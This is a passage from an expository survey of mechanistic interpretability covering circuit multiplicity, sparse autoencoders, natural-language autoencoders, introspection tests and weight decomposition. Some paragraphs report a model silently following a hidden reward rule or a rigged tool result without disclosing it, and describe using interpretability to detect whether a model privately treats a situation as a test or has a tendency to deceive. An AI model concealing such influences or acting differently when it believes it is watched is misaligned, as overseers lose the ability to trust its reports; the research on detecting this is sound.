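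Simpler maps were more informative. In the largest model, which had 410 million weights, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore seems to put the relevant information into a form that is easier to use, which agrees with the earlier findings on probes. But Sutter and colleagues could not turn this into a formal criterion, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself.

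Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps worked worse in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier ones, which looked like evidence about where the network carries the intermediate results. The difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. But for an algorithm that copied the first object into a variable, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

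### Narrowing the choice

The obvious reply, as with Putnam's rock, is to restrict the translation. Geiger and colleagues allow only a certain class of translations, such as linear ones. That excludes the lookup table, but it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which has known exceptions. It also means assuming how a network encodes information in order to find out how it does so.

Geiger and colleagues suggest settling such questions by testing how well an explanation generalizes and predicts. This seems the best answer to the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. A map that has found a real variable should still work on new cases, whereas a lookup table has no entries for them. But this test needs new cases, and XOR has only four inputs. It also doesn't help with the rival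 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because their alignment maps were already simple.

One could also prefer the smallest explanation. Some preference of this kind is necessary because adding a variable that does not affect the output leaves an explanation as accurate as before, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. But finding the smallest circuit usually takes far too much computation, and the smallest circuit can be wrong.

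*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, *A* and *B*, both copy a single input bit, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit leaves the output correct, so there are two smallest circuits, each with one unit. If *A* is set to 0 in the full network when the input is 1, the output is still 1 because of *B*, but a circuit containing only *A* would give 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the results of all such interventions.

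This supports a proposal by Méloux and colleagues that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out and give a causal reason for ignoring them. This requirement would probably rule out many of the rival explanations in their experiments. If two units both carry "at least one", a complete explanation mentions both.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. A faithful explanation must match the network's activations layer by layer, not only its outputs. But a perfect copy of the network would meet this standard and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be much shorter than what they explain, but shortening one means deciding what to leave out, and two people may decide differently.

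A third response is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful for predicting or controlling the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only if the explanations of a network also agree on untested cases, because if they disagree, at most one of them is right.

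### Rival explanations of one language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can compare some of them. Yavuz did this with questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question whose answer is "France" made one model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three models, there were 28 cases in which such a group changed the preferred answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that in 17 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

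A single explanation may account for all of these subsets. The effects of the neurons roughly added up, so any combination with a large enough total could change the answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses similar reasoning to prove that one task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. A large network has so many possible circuits that some must add up to nearly the same result. For example, if four connections contribute 3, 5, 2 and 6 to an answer's score, the first two and the last two both total 8. Small differences between totals don't change which answer wins, as long as the right answer leads by a clear margin.

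Different circuits may therefore perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. A model that has read "A B C D" and later "A B C" must continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections but didn't seem specialized, since each worked about as well on the other words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different parts of the network, and the tests detected the difference.

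Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis and reached a less reassuring conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document each system's general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file the same description. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to work out who receives something. The analyses used different published methods for scoring connections, switching them off and measuring success. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components.

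Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. In 73.2% of cases, two of these circuits chosen at random led to different statements about what produced the behaviour. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next (28%) attributed it to a few components in late layers. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. The median overlap between circuits was 4%.

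Much of this is due to differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement about layers fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. This suggests the methods do find something, but analysts would still contradict each other in about a quarter of cases.

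Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues had found for theirs. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, barely more than their accuracies alone would produce. Mahale takes this to rule out a single shared mechanism. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the least accurate circuits were right only about half the time and so hardly explain the behaviour. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples, so they differed only in their rare mistakes. Makou and colleagues also applied one method to different words, which may well find versions of the same mechanism, whereas Mahale compared different methods, which need not.

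Both studies suggest ways to report circuits more carefully. Makou and colleagues recommend running the extraction several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. Mahale suggests that analysts report what share of reasonable analyses reach the same conclusion. The loosest standard Mahale considered was 80%, and the most common conclusion about GPT-2 reached about half that.

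## Do feature dictionaries and natural-language decoders report what the network itself represents?

Researchers must choose a behaviour to explain before they can find a circuit, and a feature before they can train a probe. Two newer methods start from the activations alone. Feature dictionaries break activation vectors down into a long list of directions, and natural-language decoders are language models trained to describe those vectors in words. Both methods learn to translate activations into human terms, so what appears in the translation may come from the network or from the method itself.

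### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0),\quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87),\quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A unit in the next layer can detect the first feature by taking the dot product with *v*₁. The result is 1 if only the first feature is present and −0.5 if only the second or only the third is, and the function *f* turns the −0.5 into 0. The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first two are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with *v*₁ is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

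Researchers call this arrangement superposition. The occasional error is a price worth paying if features rarely coincide, which is plausible for language, since any one sentence touches on few topics. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general hypothesis as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j v_j$$

where *x* is an activation vector, the number of features *m* is much larger than the number of dimensions, and most of the strengths *a*ⱼ are zero. This would explain why single units in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts.

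A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns *x*, which might have 2,304 numbers, into a list *z* of perhaps 70,000 numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number in *z* by a direction of its own and adds up the results. These directions are the sparse dictionary. Training minimizes

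$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Some versions, called TopK, have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest numbers in *z*. In the example with three features, an encoder whose rows are *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ turns (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), and a decoder with the same three directions turns that back into (1, 0).

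The features come without names, so researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to summarize what they have in common. They then score the summary by whether another model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. The English label therefore comes from outside the network, although the direction it describes is supposed to come from inside.

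### Are these the network's own units?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. On a much smaller Pythia model, 42% were shared. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had no similar feature.

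Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree with each other less than smaller ones do. This is evidence against the explanation that two dictionaries differ because each has found a different part of a much longer list of real features, since larger dictionaries should then agree more. Agreement increased with longer training and with an older type of autoencoder that uses a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Earlier studies with that type and smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Agreement is some evidence that the features are real, but the penalty could also push every run towards the same wrong answer.

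For example, suppose a layer represents "blue" as (1, 0), "square" as (0, 1), and a blue square as their sum, (1, 1). A dictionary with only these two directions needs both to reconstruct the blue square, each with a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the same vector from that feature alone, with a strength and penalty of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a "blue square" feature even if the network has only "blue" and "square".

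In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in GPT-2. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some, including one for the phrase "make sure", reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others duplicated existing features or resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into pieces including ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

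The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. GPT-2 may treat Einstein as a unit for some purposes, such as recalling a birthplace, and as a combination for others. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

Nobody has the correct list of features for a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial vectors. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each vector, with some directions far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while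 a closely related type found three of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore find the right features under good conditions, but a low reconstruction error doesn't show that it has found them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no autoencoder can reliably separate two features by reconstruction alone if they always occur together. For example, if "blue" and "square" never appeared apart, the data would contain only the diagonal between their two directions.

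Finally, a dictionary can score well on interpretability even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced every token with fresh noise, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The patterns evidently come from the text, and random weights preserve them.

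This criticizes the scores more than the dictionaries. In the random copies, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in scores was also wider for smaller models. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks.

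### What steering adds

The best defence of sparse dictionaries is that changing their features can change the model's behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Features can also help to trace a computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A graph of the estimated effects between features showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and later outweighed one for 92.

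A random direction would hardly do this, but steering works with any direction that overlaps enough with something the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma and Llama models while holding some parts of the dictionaries at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.73 on a test of precise edits to the model's output and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries.

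The "random" dictionaries were less random than this suggests. In the kind that matched ordinary ones on interpretability, training could turn each direction until its cosine with its starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Unrelated directions in Gemma typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large overlap. The result therefore shows that we can't use successful edits to distinguish a feature that matches one of the network's own directions from one that only partly aligns with it, but it doesn't show that features are arbitrary.

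### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers once hoped for a complete list of a model's features, not just a useful approximation, because such a list might let them check that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose note that this hope presupposes a single correct way to divide the network into features. The underlying view, usually called the strong feature hypothesis, holds that everything a network represents or computes can be reduced to separate directions, each with one meaning.

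The circle of weekdays is already a problem for this view. A more basic objection is that saying a network understands dogs by activating a dog feature doesn't explain what makes that feature about dogs. Another feature inside the first would only raise the same question. The answer has to lie in what produces the feature and what the rest of the network does with it, as causal and functional theories of content hold. A list of features would then be the start of an explanation, because someone would still have to work out how the network uses each one.

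A network may also do things that no feature represents. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that a programmer described as thinking it should get its queen out early. No line of code contained such a rule, and the habit resulted from many calculations about other things. If a model's tendency to deceive were like this, even a complete dictionary could lack a feature for deception, so the absence of one would not show that the model lacks the tendency.

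Supporters can reply that the missing features exist but mean nothing to people. This reply makes the hypothesis very hard to refute and removes most of the list's appeal.

By 2026, researchers mostly treated dictionaries as tools for exploration. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them valuable in June and reported new variants. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had acknowledged that such tools "don't speak for themselves", because trained researchers have to interpret their output.

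### Training a model to describe activations

A second language model, called the verbalizer, can do some of this interpreting. Researchers insert an activation vector from the target model into the verbalizer in place of a word, then ask the verbalizer what the vector contains. The Patchscopes method needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions whose answers researchers know from the target's input. But researchers can create such training data only when they already know what the activations should contain.

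Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with an autoencoder whose middle layer is English text. The verbalizer turns a vector *h* into a description, and another model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector *ĥ*. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. Both models start as copies of the target. Training was unstable from there, because the verbalizer produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of the input text that Claude had written. After the main training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance.

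This objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. Yet the descriptions helped Anthropic find a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Long before the answer began, the descriptions referred to the language of the answer and almost never to others. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

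Researchers can also use the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one test, the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at one token to say that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. Similar edits to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

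### Could the text alone have told us?

A description of an activation vector might be no more than a description of the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving a model the input text instead of the activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, it did at least as well on average:

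| Target and verbalizer | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

These questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input. To test whether one can, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries. The target learned the facts, but the verbalizers, which had not seen the biographies, got every answer wrong. The test is harsh because the answers were made-up words that a verbalizer had to spell out from the activations.

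In a more informative test, Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer about the invented people too, with at most ten possible answers to each question. When the target also knew the facts, LIT was right 24% of the time on average and Patchscopes 35%. When the target had never encountered these people, the figures were 27% and 37%. A faithful verbalizer should have done much worse in the second case. The verbalizer apparently recognized the names and answered from its own knowledge. However, a linear probe trained on the knowledgeable target's activations was right only 25% of the time, so the facts may not have been there in an easily readable form.

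Natural language autoencoders differ from both methods, but the same suspicion applies to them. The reconstructor is made from the target's own early and middle layers, so a good paraphrase of the input should already produce roughly the right activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably do well on all their numerical tests of whether descriptions are informative. They also found many false statements about the input in the descriptions, so they advise readers to trust themes that recur over several tokens. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 were right about themes 64% of the time and about specific details 24% of the time.

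*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Its experiment used a small Qwen model and replaced Claude's initial summaries with deliberately false ones. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One that started from normal summaries explained 70%. Training did remove useless text, such as a call for the destruction of Carthage that was added to the end of every summary and disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. The false claims may have survived because they were still loosely related to the topic and usually quoted the last word correctly, which seems to matter most for reconstruction. A larger model may do better. Even with normal summaries, only 7.6% of the Qwen autoencoder's claims were plausible after training, far below the rates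 for Opus 4.6.

The foreign-language case is harder to explain as the verbalizer's inference from the text, since an English question gives little reason to think of Russian. It involved only five conversations, but the faulty training data provided independent confirmation. Anthropic's main use of the method, detecting whether a model privately treats a situation as a test, has no such check. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in artificial scenarios than in real use, and less often after researchers made the scenarios more realistic. A verbalizer that judged only from the text would show the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered the model's awareness of being tested, and the descriptions changed as predicted. This is better evidence because steering changes the activations but not the prompt.

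### Asking the model itself

The same idea allows a test of what a model can report about its own states. Experimenters add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the activations and ask the model what it notices. They can check the answer because they know which concept they added, and the model can't get it from the prompt because it doesn't appear there. Lindsey ran this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 in Anthropic's interpretability journal, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarize the result by saying that models can "sometimes" report the injected concept.

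Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread whatever the question, so the word "bread" in an answer isn't enough to count as a report. The evidence would be more convincing if the model first noted that something unusual was present, and did not do so when nobody had injected anything. Even then, an injected vector creates an artificial state, so success wouldn't show that a model can describe its ordinary states. Li and colleagues call the wider findings on whether models can introspect "mixed".

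*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, approaches self-report from the other side. It asks which parts of an activation vector a model is in a position to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues measure how small changes in a middle layer affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. If raising one number by 0.1 raises a number in the final layer by 0.3, the entry for that pair is 3. They collect these entries in a table, average it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*, and calculate

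$$\text{scores} = W_U\,J\,h$$

where *W*_U is the model's own table of output weights. (The full formula also rescales the vector and turns the scores into probabilities.) The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones that *h* tends to make the model say, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

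This is also a dictionary, with one direction per token, but the names come from the network's output weights instead of a person or a second model, and it uses no random starting weights. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, the same vector can still be split into token directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many directions may be combined, and they call the limit "somewhat arbitrary". The basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

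The directions affect more than what the model says. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour in the same situations improved even without the interruption. Removing the newly trained concepts from the activations largely undid the improvement. It therefore seems that what a model would say about a situation depends partly on the same representations as how it handles the situation without commenting on it, so self-reports may have some basis in fact.

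The name "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its contents available for speech and reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found as a "reportable" part of the model's middle layers. Most of the model's features lie outside this part, including many that the model uses to parse its input and write fluent text. Even an accurate report of everything in the workspace would therefore leave out most of the model's processing.

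## What can be recovered by decomposing the weights?

Probes, dictionaries and verbalizers all work on activations, which a network produces only when given an input, so they can miss behaviour that the tested inputs don't trigger. In the XOR network described earlier, one hidden unit outputs *f*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A researcher who tried only those three would conclude that the unit does nothing. Its weights and its constant of −1 show that it responds to (1, 1), even if nobody tries that input. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together specify its behaviour on every possible input.

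Single weights are hard to interpret. In an ordinary "dense" network, nearly all of them are nonzero, and because of superposition each one usually helps to process several unrelated features. Neuroscientists face a similar problem. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) reports that neurons across the brain typically respond to mixtures of variables, so a connection to such a neuron serves several purposes at once. Reordering or rescaling hidden units also changes the weights without affecting the output, so the exact value of one weight may mean little.

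### One matrix, two pieces

Parameter decomposition therefore looks for larger parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, for example

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the right have rank one, so each responds to a single pattern in the input and always outputs the same pattern, at varying strength. We can write such a matrix as *UV*ᵀ, where *V* is the input pattern and *U* the output pattern. The first piece has *V* = (1, 1) and *U* = (2, 1), so it takes the dot product of the input with (1, 1) and outputs that multiple of (2, 1). In the second piece, *V* and *U* are both (1, −1).

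For the input (1, 1), the first piece outputs (4, 2) and the second outputs (0, 0), so we could remove the second without changing the result. For the input (1, −1), we could remove the first. This is hard to see from the four original weights. The 0 at the lower left looks like a missing connection, although it is the sum of a 1 in one piece and a −1 in the other.

The same matrix has many other splits. We could, for instance, put each column in a piece of its own:

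$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the network receives only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first split needs one piece per input, while the column split needs both of its pieces. If it receives only multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split needs fewer pieces. The best split depends on the inputs as well as the weights, which is why parameter decomposition still needs data.

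### Testing which pieces matter

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each *UV*ᵀ is a parameter component, and Δ is the remainder, so the components and Δ always sum to the original matrix. Training keeps Δ small. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

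A second network receives the model's activations and predicts how important each component is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training tests these predictions by weakening the components that are supposedly unimportant:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\, \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Here *g* is the predicted importance of a component and *m* is the strength at which it stays in the model. A component with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full, while one with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength. The remainder Δ always counts as removable. For any allowed choice of *m*, the model should give almost the same probabilities for the next token as the original. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the difference by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. There are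 too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so they choose some at random and search for others that make the divergence as large as possible.

Two penalties keep the explanation short and simple. The first applies to the total importance of the components at each token, which favours using few of them. The second applies to components that are important at many tokens, and is meant to break up any component that has two unrelated functions.

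Unneeded components must be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose one component adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary. The requirement also keeps training from producing a lookup table like the one in the proof that any algorithm can be mapped onto any network. In such a table, each training text would have its own component, which would give the right output for that text and be marked as unneeded for all the others. Under the requirement, the components for other texts may be switched on at any time, and their outputs would then interfere with the right one.

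This protection matters more because the network that predicts importance is large. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, compared with 67 million in the model it analyses. It never supplies an output itself, but a network of that size could probably learn to pick a convenient set of components for each text.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

The model had four transformer blocks and 28 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 components for its 24 matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 at any one token. When they repeated it with between half and four times as many components available, the number in use hardly changed. Activation-based dictionaries trained on the same model used nearly all their available features. Parameter decomposition therefore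 seems to avoid the problem that a dictionary's features depend on its size.

Many components had a recognizable role. One was active on "it" and another on "and", "or" and "but". In a test where a language model had to spot the odd one out among example texts, components scored about as well as dictionary features. A transformer splits attention among several parallel "heads". Most attention components spanned several heads, although researchers often study heads one at a time. Removing one of these components sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads.

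For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six components were enough to raise this to 0.895. These components form two pathways. One carries information about the gender of "princess" to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

This explanation fails the stricter test. When Bushnaq and colleagues let a search switch the other components on or off, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 components held up much better, though the search could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six components promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, since researchers usually test a circuit only with everything else removed.

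Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to edit the model by changing one component. They picked one that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its output pattern with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. However, standard fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and they admit that they chose an easy case.

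The decomposition has three larger problems:

- **It breaks under a longer search.** After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded components ruin the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because a search can exploit random interference between components, but they have no rule for how much is enough.
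- **Different runs find different components.** Between two runs, the best-matching input patterns had an average cosine of 0.52 and the output patterns 0.48, compared with about 0.13 before training. Dictionaries trained in the usual way reached 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.
- **It does not yet explain the computation.** Their diagrams show how strongly one component affects another for a given text, but not what function connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a diagram.

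As with dictionary features, the names of the components come from a language model outside the network. Even the word "princess" is not in the 24 matrices, which only process vectors. A separate table links token numbers to words. If someone replaced it with a table for another language, the same sequences of token numbers would still produce the same components.

### Looking for one skill at a time

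Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) proposes a version that needs less, because it looks only for the components the model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

It isn't enough to run the original method on those inputs alone. Suppose (1, 1) is the only input to the small matrix above, so the required output is (4, 2). Both of these pieces produce it:

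$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

But for the input (1, 0), the first outputs (2, 1) and the second (4, 2). We can't tell from the target data which is right, and removing the wrong one would have unpredictable effects on everything else. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on ordinary text at the same time. Each matrix gets a catch-all component for whatever isn't needed for the target inputs. This component stays on for ordinary text, but for target inputs the search may remove any part of it.

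They applied this to the same four-block model, with CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, as the target. The method found 1,638 components using about 7% of the computation the full decomposition took. To check the result, they ran a model made of only these components. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. Given English text, the model mostly predicted "the".

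A second test used a model with 12 blocks and 85 million weights outside its token table. In Python code, "import numpy as" normally continues with "np", and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey could erase either completion by removing a few components, with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the output patterns of two pairs of components, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is probably the best evidence that components match something the model uses, because they were never trained to keep working after a swap. The two phrases are short and memorized, though, so general knowledge may be much harder to edit.

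The number of components depends heavily on the choice of target. The two import phrases use at least 1,708 components in the full decomposition of the four-block model, but only 77 in the targeted one. Components that are always active together on the target data can merge because there is no way to distinguish them using those data.

Backup mechanisms are a more serious difficulty. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two separate layers, either of which was enough on its own. The method missed many of the components involved, because it favours short explanations and one copy is enough to reproduce the output. Early signs of the same problem appeared with CSS. Using the method to delete a dangerous fact might therefore remove one copy and leave another.

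Like activation-based methods, both versions can also miss a mechanism that responds only to inputs absent from the data, because nothing in training would give it a component of its own. The weights determine what the network would do with such inputs, but the decomposition may not show it.

### Training models with fewer weights

Another approach is to train a model in which most weights are zero, so that the rest may be simple enough to understand one by one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most in a collection of texts, and used a language model to describe what those places had in common. Its descriptions were short Python functions, such as one that checks whether a letter follows a quotation mark.

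They scored each function by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the function applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it where the function applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the function accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, those places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 0.80, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically.

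| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, sampled from the layers between the attention layers. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The dense models' scores on the original text show how easily a language model can find a description that fails on other text. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably.

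Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no passing explanation. A passing explanation also covers only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes there. For example, one weight in the story model matters near words such as "called" and "shouted". This links the weight to certain strings of letters, but a reader has to supply the fact that the words are about speech. The approach also doesn't explain existing models, because it requires training a sparse one first.

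### Giving the weights to a language model

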